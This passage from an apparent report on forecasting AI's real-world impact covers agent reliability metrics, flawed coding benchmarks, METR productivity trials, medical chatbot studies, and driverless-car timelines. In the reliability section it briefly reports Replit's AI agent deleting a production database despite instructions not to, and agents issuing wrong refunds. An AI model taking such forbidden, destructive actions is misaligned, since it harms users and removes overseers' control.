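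Margondai and colleagues consider the trend in GDPval scores more informative than their level. The best score roughly tripled between the 2024 and 2025 generations of models. They also point out that OpenAI was grading its own models and that the expert graders agreed with one another only to a limited extent. They add that the popular claim of AI doing the tasks a hundred times faster and more cheaply counts only the cost of running the model. A company would also have to pay people to specify the task, check the output and fit it into their other work.

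In December 2025 OpenAI reported a GDPval score of 70.9% for GPT-5.2. That score and the 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index both come from models that predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, so neither is a good guide to what agents can do now. A forecaster can still use the difference between the tests by asking which one more closely resembles the job in question. GDPval is closer to the work of an accountant writing a memo, and the Remote Labor Index is closer to that of a small animation studio.

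### What an average hides

An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks could be almost ready to work alone or far from ready, depending on how its failures are distributed. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures reliability separately from accuracy, using ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into four dimensions, measured by twelve metrics that each range from 0 to 1.

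| Dimension | Metrics | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, use of resources | Repeated runs of a task go the same way and cost about the same |
| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded instructions | Accuracy holds up when conditions change |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's confidence shows when it is likely to be right |
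| Safety | Compliance, severity of harm | The agent seldom breaks rules, and does little damage when it does |

The metric for consistent outcomes uses p, the share of repeated runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task:

outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds (p = 1) or always fails (p = 0), because both results are equally consistent. It scores 0 if the agent succeeds half the time.

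Suppose two tax agents each complete 90% of returns correctly. The first has a 90% chance of getting any given return right, so each return scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64, and the agent's consistency is also 0.64. The second always succeeds on nine returns out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so every return scores 1 and the agent's consistency is 1. A firm could learn which returns the second agent can't handle and give them to an accountant, but it would have to check every return the first agent completes.

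The difference grows when a job repeats. If a client needs the same filing every quarter for two years, the first agent has a 43% chance (0.9^8) of getting all eight right. The second agent will get all eight right or all eight wrong, and the firm will probably know which after the first filing.

The other metrics are also simple to calculate. Each robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. If rewording its instructions lowers an agent's accuracy from 60% to 54%, the agent scores 0.9. Resource consistency falls as costs vary more between runs. If cost is the only resource counted and its standard deviation is half its average, the score is e^(−0.5), or about 0.61. Of the two metrics for actions, one compares how often each type of action appears in different runs, and the other measures how many changes would turn one run's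 sequence of actions into another's.

Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. The Brier score combines discrimination with calibration. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. An agent that was 80% confident scores 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 on a task it got right and 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 on one it got wrong.

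The researchers calculate safety by multiplying the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtracting the result from 1. They left safety out of the overall reliability score, which averages the other three dimensions, because averaging would make an agent look excellent even if it caused a catastrophe 1% of the time.

### Two years of models on two benchmarks

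Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The oldest included GPT-4 Turbo, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The first benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require an agent to search the web, handle files and combine what it finds. In the second, τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers who want refunds or changes to their bookings. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

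Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail 20% of the time, and changed the format of dates, names and other data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model then checked for rule violations, such as refunding a customer more than they had paid.

Accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little, with a moderate gain on τ-bench and a barely visible one on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks make consistent behaviour easier because they have fixed tools and a limited choice of actions. If so, agents may be less consistent on open-ended work, although other differences between the benchmarks could also explain the result.

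Agents often solved a task on some runs and failed it on others. They tended to choose the same types of action in each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to approach a problem. Most models handled broken tools and changed formats well, but several did noticeably worse on GAIA when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning. This weakness matters in a product because a customer is more likely to phrase a request unusually than to cause a server error.

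The newer models' average confidence rating came closer to their average accuracy, especially for Claude models. On GAIA, however, the models got no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some recent ones got worse. An accountant therefore couldn't rely on good calibration alone to decide which entries to check.

The newest models also broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. In the airline test, every model's most common violation was making a wrong charge or refund. An airline could probably tolerate a few small errors of this kind, but not a model that shows one customer's data to another.

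These findings fit the way companies have used agents so far. Coding assistants make mistakes, but programmers have widely adopted them because a person reads the code before it takes effect. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no such check. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own. Forecasts of assisted work can therefore rely more on average scores than forecasts of full automation can.

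### How far to trust the reliability result

The researchers list several limits of their study. They used two benchmarks and one harness for each, so a better harness might produce a different result. A language model judged safety and may have made mistakes. Other researchers could reasonably choose different metrics or weights. The researchers set the temperature to zero for the models that allow it, which removes deliberate randomness from their answers, so these models might be even less consistent in normal use.

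The formulas also explain part of the slow progress. An agent that always fails a task scores 1 for consistency. If the agent improves until it succeeds half the time, its score falls to 0, and the score returns to 1 only when the agent always succeeds. An agent with a 30% chance of success on every task gets the same consistency score, 0.16, as one with a 70% chance. Models that are getting better at hard tasks can therefore look less consistent for a while, even though a customer would prefer them to the earlier versions.

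Five runs per task are also too few to measure p precisely, and random error in the estimate of p raises the score on average. For the agent with a 90% chance of success on every task, the expected score from five runs is 0.64 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 5, or about 0.71. An agent that succeeds at random half the time would score about 0.2 instead of 0. The low scores in the study are therefore, if anything, slightly too high.

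Two of the robustness metrics were already close to their maximum for most models, so the study doesn't show that reliability has stopped improving everywhere. Its firmest evidence is on consistent outcomes and, on GAIA, the ability to tell successes from failures. The newest models had plenty of room to improve in these areas but mostly did not.

An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, so a sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but say current agents are far from that accurate on realistic tasks. The newest models they tested predate GPT-6 Astra, and accuracy has kept rising since. A model that now scores close to 100% on a benchmark can't be very inconsistent on it, but on harder work inconsistency could be as bad as before.

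The paper also matches its metrics to past failures, such as when the coding company Replit's AI agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. It concludes that suitable tests could have revealed each weakness before release. This is plausible, but it is a judgement made in hindsight, and nobody has yet shown that agents with higher reliability scores cause fewer incidents in use.

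### When a test understates ability

SWE-bench's automatic tests pass some poor solutions and also fail some correct ones. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because its models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems (about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

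OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a later audit of coding tests, explains how this happens. The tests come from real projects, where developers wrote them to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with the maintainers. For example, if a test requires the name that the original developer gave a new function, an agent that wrote an equally good function under another name will fail.

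If the flawed tests rejected every correct solution, no honest solver could score above about 84%, but Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. The tests may reject only some correct solutions, or models may have memorized the original fixes, which would inflate their scores. OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

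A hypothetical example shows how two errors in automatic tests, rejecting correct solutions and passing unmergeable code, might combine. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 problems, and maintainers would merge half of those solutions, or 30. Suppose also that a quarter of the 40 failed solutions are actually correct, and maintainers would merge half of those, or 5. The agent has then produced 35 mergeable solutions, so the automatic score of 60 is much too high as a measure of mergeable code. Correcting only for the passing solutions that maintainers would refuse gives 30, which is slightly too low.

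The harness can hide far more of a model's ability than a faulty scoring rule can. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which treats every developer's model alike. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features OpenAI designed to manage a long history of moves. Both results came out on the same day, so none of the 37-point difference reflects progress over time.

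The lower score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and ARC Prize uses it that way. The higher score is closer to what customers could achieve if their product uses the same features. Forecasters who date a capability by the first high score on a standard harness could be late by as long as developers take to build a better harness, which in this case was no time.

Neither result shows how Astra would do in an ordinary office. The games are unfamiliar to the model, but they have fixed rules, and a program can check with certainty whether a player has won. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

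### What the robot figures compare

Robots seem to be the clearest example of laboratory success and practical failure. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, states in its highlights that robots succeeded in 89.4% of software simulations but "only 12% of real household tasks". Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* gives folding clothes and washing dishes as examples of the real tasks. Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, used the heading "Great in the lab, lost in the living room", and Margondai and colleagues repeated the 12% as a result for real tasks.

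But both figures come from simulations, so neither test put a robot in a real home. The 89.4% is the best method's average on 18 tasks from a benchmark called RLBench, such as picking up an object or stacking items. The 12% is the best result on household activities from BEHAVIOR-1K, which the body of the Stanford HAI report correctly describes as a simulation benchmark. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Call for Participation* invited teams to attempt 50 full-length tasks "in a realistic simulator".

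The tasks are not comparable either. An RLBench task is short and usually involves one manipulation. A household activity in BEHAVIOR can require a robot to search several rooms, open cupboards, move many objects and leave everything in the right state. The winning team fully completed 12.4% of its attempts and scored about 26% with partial credit.

The length of the chores alone could account for a difference this large. If a robot had an 89.4% chance of completing each step, and every step had to succeed, it would complete a 19-step chore about 12% of the time. This is only an illustration, because the two results come from different systems in different simulators.

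In practice a robot can sometimes correct a mistake and carry on, but the winning system had little chance to learn how. The Robot Learning Collective, which built it, notes that the training data had 200 demonstrations of each task, all of them successful. None showed a person dropping a plate and picking it up again. Better training data might therefore raise the score quite quickly.

The organisers have expanded the BEHAVIOR Challenge to 100 tasks for 2026. It ranks teams by an average score that includes partial credit, so anyone measuring progress since 2025 should compare that score with the 26%, not the 12.4% for complete tasks.

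Comparing laboratories with real settings requires physical robots. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, examines what robots can do on specific industrial, household and navigation tasks. Roboticists interviewed for the review said that robots picking items or unloading boxes in warehouses succeed more than 99% of the time. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence averaged around 52% reliability on a set of difficult household-style challenges, such as turning a key in a lock. Some robots in commercial use are therefore far more reliable than others in a laboratory, because their tasks are simpler and their surroundings more controlled.

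Some results in that review come from companies' own demonstrations, so they also need to be read with care. Figure, a maker of humanoid robots, claimed 95% accuracy for a robot that sorted packages for an hour in an unedited video. The robot took about four times as long as a person would, and the demonstration did not include other types of package. Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a robot can handle new objects or places without a demonstration. They found good evidence of this ability for folding laundry and tidying, where Physical Intelligence's models worked in homes that were new to them, but almost none for other household tasks.

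A warehouse robot can do without much of this flexibility. Amazon can arrange the shelves to suit its Vulcan robot, keep people out of the area, and send a worker when the robot can't pick up an item. A household robot would have to cope with a new set of pans, a different duvet or furniture that somebody had moved.

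## What happens when people and organisations use the system?

Most AI products need a person to describe the problem, decide whether to believe the answer, and act on it, and a colleague may have to approve the result. Each step takes time and can go wrong, so a capable system may help its users much less than its test scores suggest. The best measurements come from programming and medicine, where researchers have compared people with and without an AI system.

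### Programmers who worked more slowly with AI

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects to find out how much AI helped them with their ordinary work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and it had more than a million lines of code.

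The developers listed real jobs they wanted to do, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for each job. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

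The researchers measured the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, but it increased it by 19% (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%.

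The developers misjudged how much AI would help, but they were not bad at estimating in general. Their predictions for individual jobs correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, whether or not they could use AI.

Screen recordings partly show where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five: excessive optimism about AI, the developers' deep knowledge of their own projects, the size and complexity of those projects, unreliable output, and unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacked. They warned that the trial was too small to test these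 explanations separately.

Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed them by about as much as it slowed the others, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. This weakens the popular objection that the developers did not know how to use the tool.

The 19% slowdown applies to developers who knew their code better than almost anyone else, using models that companies have since replaced several times. Becker and colleagues said that AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and that later models might help even these developers. The gap between how much developers thought AI helped and its measured effect is more likely to last, and it's a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

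### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

METR started a larger trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones took 4% less. The confidence intervals were −38% to +9% and −15% to +9%, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

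METR considered the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of the participants, 30% to 50% told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to five of them and halves the time for the other five. If she submits all ten, the average time with AI is 1.5 hours, a saving of 25%. If she holds back four of the tasks that AI speeds up, only one of the remaining six benefits, and the average saving falls to about 8%. The coin toss still allows a fair comparison between the submitted tasks, but the result understates the saving across all her work.

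Losing the most enthusiastic developers has the same effect. The effect also occurs if developers give up on the slowest tasks they have to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. It was also hard to measure how long tasks took, because people who run several AI agents at once often work on something else while they wait.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the time saved. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states more firmly that the new data suggest a "material acceleration" from recent models. This is a reasonable judgement about the direction of the effect, but it rests as much on interviews and the argument about selection as on the measurements, and it does not give a reliable estimate of the effect's size.

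The original trial had some selection too. One participant wrote, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, that he had held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI, as well as large open-ended ones on which AI might have helped more. The 19% slowdown may therefore be too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on those developers' work as a whole, even if it is accurate for the tasks they submitted.

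This problem gets worse as the tools improve. The people who gain most from them are the least willing to give them up, so a trial that compares AI with no AI is easiest to run when AI makes little difference.

### What METR has tried since

METR has since tried several substitutes. In one, an AI judge estimated how long the tasks in 5,305 Claude Code transcripts would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The transcripts came from seven METR staff in January 2026. METR (2026) compared those estimates with the time the staff actually spent and calculated speed-ups of about 1.5 to 13 times. But the staff had chosen to use AI for all of these tasks, so the figures do not apply to their whole jobs.

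METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. A researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken a week by hand, but her project may hardly need one.

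There are good reasons to think even the lower numbers are too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. Respondents thought AI had already made them 1.3 times as productive in March 2025, when the developers in METR's trial were working more slowly with it. The two groups were doing different work, so the survey estimate and the trial result could both be right, but the developers in the trial had also thought AI was making them faster.

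The latest study compared two AI models, so no participant had to work without AI. In METR's pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 users needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 users achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

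This is good evidence that a better model can make its users faster, at least on this task. It doesn't show how much faster either group was than people working without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because anyone can immediately measure whether the script runs faster, while most research has no comparable score.

### When the public asks a chatbot for medical advice

The developers in METR's trials could at least recognise bad code. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms usually can't judge the answer, and they may not know which symptoms to mention.

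In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether LLMs helped 1,298 people in the UK assess medical problems. Each participant read a description of someone with a medical problem, drawn from ten cases, then had to name conditions that might explain it and decide what to do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they liked, which for most people meant a search engine.

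When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, they identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the group without a model. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time.

In the transcripts, users often left out important symptoms. The models sometimes misinterpreted what users wrote or mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and small differences in wording could change the advice. When two people described similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, a model advised one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often didn't include it in their final answer.

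Losses at each step can multiply into a gap this large. Suppose, with invented figures, that users give enough information 75% of the time, that a fully informed model names the right condition 90% of the time, and that users pick it out of the model's suggestions 50% of the time. The chance of a correct final answer is then 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 34%. A better model might help little, because if its accuracy rose from 90% to 100% and nothing else changed, that chance would rise only to 37.5%.

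Bean and colleagues also found that tests with simulated patients did not predict how well real people would do. Several of the tests described earlier have this weakness, including TaxLab, which simulates a taxpayer, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customers. Real customers forget things, misread questions and ignore good advice.

The exact figures may no longer hold. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one that asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear recommendation could close much of the gap. The participants were also acting out a case, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms more fully or take the answer more seriously. But the trial shows that a model's score on medical questions can't be used to estimate how well it will advise the public.

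### A sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

Hospitals had a similar problem before chatbots. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early treatment is vital. The Epic Sepsis Model, part of a widely used medical records system, recalculates each patient's risk every 20 minutes.

Models that predict sepsis are usually judged by their discrimination, the chance that the model ranks a patient who develops sepsis above one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model, but when Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it independently on 38,455 hospital stays, it scored 0.63. At the threshold for alerting staff, it caught only 33% of the patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026), a review of trials in software and medicine, uses these figures as one of its main examples.

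A later study suggests one reason why such a model can look better than it is. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* describes how researchers examined the scores given to 77,000 adults in the university's hospitals, varying only the cut-off for the predictions they counted.

| Predictions counted | Chance of ranking a sepsis patient higher |
|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 87% |
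| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 62% |
| Before anyone ordered a blood culture | 53% |

Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection. The researchers think the model used this kind of information, so its score went up partly because a doctor already suspected an infection. If so, the model would do well on complete medical records but add little on the ward, where the doctor needs a warning before she suspects one.

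The Epic model is a conventional prediction system and much older than today's chatbots, so its accuracy is no guide to theirs. But the same mistake can easily happen with newer systems. For example, if a firm tested a tax agent on old client files, the files might contain letters that an accountant had requested after spotting a problem. The agent would seem to find the problem by itself, but it might miss a similar problem in a new file without such letters.

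### How do software and medicine compare?

Lobentanzer argues that people systematically expect too much of AI in both fields. The table gives the main comparisons in his review. Ambient scribes are products that listen to a medical appointment and draft the doctor's notes.

| System | Expectation or claim | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools for experienced developers | 24% less time | 19% more time |
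| GitHub Copilot, on a set exercise | About 35% more productive, by users' own estimate | 56% faster |
| Microsoft's DAX scribe | 5 minutes saved per appointment | About 46 seconds per patient in one study, no clear effect in a randomised trial |
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 |
| IBM's Watson for Oncology | Up to 96% agreement with specialists on lung cancer | 48.9% strict agreement on colon cancer |

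The Copilot trial contradicts the general claim, because freelance programmers who used Copilot to build a simple web server underestimated how much it had helped them. The task was easy and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included many similar programs. Lobentanzer attributes the difference between the Copilot and METR results to the complexity of the work. That is plausible, but the trials also used different tools and very different participants, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

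He is also more certain than METR about why its developers were slower. The review states that checking and fixing the AI's code took longer than the AI saved in writing it. Becker and colleagues listed unreliable output as only one of five likely causes, and found that developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. The review is dated 25 February 2026, the day after METR's update, so it does not include the signs of a speed-up either.

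The Watson comparison is weak because it compares results for lung cancer in one country with results for colon cancer in another. Under a looser definition of agreement, the colon cancer figure rises to 65.8%. The Epic comparison is better because both figures use the same measure of accuracy for the same product.

The strongest medical evidence is on scribes. In a randomised trial with 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, a scribe called Nabla reduced the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5%. Another, DAX, reduced it by 1.7%, which could easily have been chance. But doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their appointments, and roughly 15% of those who had one never used it. If the whole 9.5% came from the appointments in which doctors used Nabla, the saving in those appointments was nearly 30%. The 9.5% average is the right figure for a hospital deciding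 whether to pay for the product, but a forecaster who expects use to grow should also consider the 30%.

Microsoft's claim of five minutes saved per appointment may refer to more than writing notes, so the measured results don't directly refute it. In a separate study of DAX, doctors spent less time on documentation overall but more time on records after hours, which suggests they put off some of the work until the evening.

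Doctors also misjudged their own savings, though less badly than the programmers did. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought that a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those doctors had not saved measurably more than the others. Greater use was associated with slightly less documentation time, about 30 seconds less per scheduled hour for every extra 10 percentage points of use. At that rate, a doctor who went from never using a scribe to using one in half her appointments would save about 20 minutes in an eight-hour day.

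Lobentanzer's argument that an average hides who benefits is better supported. In a study of 5,172 customer-support workers, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average, with most of the gain going to less experienced workers. The best workers gained little and sometimes gave worse answers. The scribes mostly helped doctors who had been slow at documentation. METR's experienced developers, working on projects they knew well, were close to a worst case for the AI tools of early 2025. A forecast based on novices will therefore be too optimistic about experts, and one based on experts will be too pessimistic about novices.

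### From a faster task to a faster firm

Even a real saving on one task may do little for a company, because the other tasks still take as long as before. If coding is a share s of the work and becomes k times faster, the new total time, as a fraction of the old, is

(1 − s) + s / k

Suppose coding takes 30% of the time needed to produce a piece of software, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing code, testing it and talking to customers. If AI makes only the coding three times faster, the total time falls by 20% (0.7 + 0.3 / 3 = 0.8). Computer scientists call this limit on the overall speedup Amdahl's law.

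| Speed of coding | Fall in total time | Rise in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times faster | 15% | 18% |
| 3 times faster | 20% | 25% |
| 10 times faster | 27% | 37% |
| Instant | 30% | 43% |

The share of time spent on coding varies between firms. Dubach (2026), a blogger on technology and business, puts it at 25% to 35%. At that share, making coding three times faster would save 17% to 23% of the total time.

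The calculation assumes that the other work stays the same, but faster coding can add to it. If code review originally took 20% of the time and now takes 50% longer, the total rises from 80% to 90% of the original time, and half the saving disappears. If review takes twice as long, the whole saving disappears. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data that suggest this is happening. The data cover 22,000 developers and come from Faros AI, which tracks engineering teams' work. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review times, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than their output. Faros sells its measurements to managers who worry about such problems, so independent confirmation would be useful.

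Early field experiments, using tools that mostly suggested the next few lines of code, found moderate gains in output. Developers with GitHub Copilot completed 12.9% to 21.8% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 7.5% to 8.7% more at Accenture, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). Across three experiments with 4,867 developers, the average gain in completed tasks was 26%.

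The increases have been much larger with agents that write whole changes. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), He and colleagues followed the same developers at one company for 28 months. The study began before most of the developers used AI and continued through a company-wide "2x" mandate, until AI tools were writing most of the code. Pull requests reached 2.09 times their original level.

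That is more than the formula allows. If coding is 30% of the work and everything else takes as long as before, output can't rise by more than 43%, even if coding becomes instant. The developers must therefore have spent less time on the other work for each pull request, worked longer, or made smaller pull requests. If a company asks for twice as much output, its developers may also make twice as many pull requests without producing twice as much useful software.

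Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared AI's effects at different stages of software production. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*). Counting lines of code or changes would therefore suggest a much larger effect than the software's users might notice. There is probably still some benefit, since downloads may respond slowly and a release can be much better without attracting more users. But the 30% is a better starting point than the 180% for a forecast about the software industry.

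### A test case inside an AI company

Anthropic should be close to a best case, since its staff have the newest models and know how to use them. The company reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this meant for their research. Kwa (2026) used a standard formula from economics:

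gain in research output = M^β

M is the factor by which the amount of code increased, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If β is one half, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times as much research. In this formula, unlike the bottleneck formula, researchers can make up for a shortage of other work with more code, for example by running an extra analysis instead of discussing which one to run. Under a strict bottleneck with β at one half, the amount of code could not have doubled, because the other work would have limited it.

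The result depends heavily on whether the new code is as useful as the old. In METR's first trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though that figure is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4-fold, and Kwa's more detailed model gives a roughly twofold gain. Researchers may also be writing code they barely need, because writing it has become quick and enjoyable. Kwa's own estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

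When output per researcher rises, the company's progress speeds up by less, because training a model also takes a lot of computing. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the speed-up in progress equals the gain in labour raised to the power of 0.55, if computing stays the same. By that rule, a 2.8-fold gain in output per researcher would make progress about 1.8 times as fast.

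METR later examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's benchmark scores had been rising only 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). By Greenblatt's rule, a 12-fold gain in labour should have made progress almost four times as fast. The comparison is rough because the staff were describing October 2026, while the benchmark trend covers a whole year of improving models.

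Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people had answered quick polls without much thought and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company. METR attributed about 80% of the faster progress to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It also warned that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

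Outsiders can do little to verify these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster.

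## How long does wide use take?

An AI system that helps its first users can still take years to reach everyone else. Driverless cars have one of the longest records of this delay, because engineers demonstrated them decades ago, executives promised them by particular dates, and companies must now report many rides to regulators. Chatbots have reached far more people in much less time, although most use them lightly. Researchers disagree about which is the better guide to future AI systems.

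### Thirty years of driverless cars

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a minivan that steered itself 98% of the way while they worked the accelerator and brakes. Ten years later, five vehicles with nobody on board completed a 132-mile desert race held by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Google started the project that became Waymo in 2009, and in 2015 one of its cars carried a blind man, Steve Mahan, through Austin with nobody else inside. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. The service opened 5 to 25 years after the first demonstration, depending on which demonstration counts as the first, and it covered only one area.

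Executives had promised much more. In 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in commercial ride services by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, keeps a list of 20 such predictions from around 2017. Eighteen had fallen due by the end of 2025, and none had come true, according to his *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). He chose the list himself and judges it strictly, but the consistent over-optimism is still striking.

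The promises have continued. In October 2025 Musk said that Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin would grow to 500 cars that year. By November he was talking about doubling the fleet, which Brooks puts at about 60 cars. Tesla also planned to reach six more cities by the end of the year but reached none.

Brooks published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and reviews them every year. In most of them, he says that something will not happen before a given year.

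| Brooks's prediction for US driverless taxis | No earlier than | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in late 2020, with remote staff |
| Ten major cities, over larger areas | 2025 | Waymo had five at the end of 2025 and has since passed ten |
| Any pick-up and drop-off point within part of a major city | 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by January 2025 |
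| 50 of the 100 biggest cities | 2028 | Waymo operates in 15 |

Brooks was much closer than the executives, but his accuracy is hard to judge. A passenger in San Francisco would probably say that his 2032 prediction was about seven years too pessimistic. Brooks replies that in 2018 everyone imagined cars that needed no human help, and that Waymo still chooses where its cars stop. His predictions are also easier to get right because of their form. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028 or 2060, so it gives a forecaster the earliest date but not a likely one.

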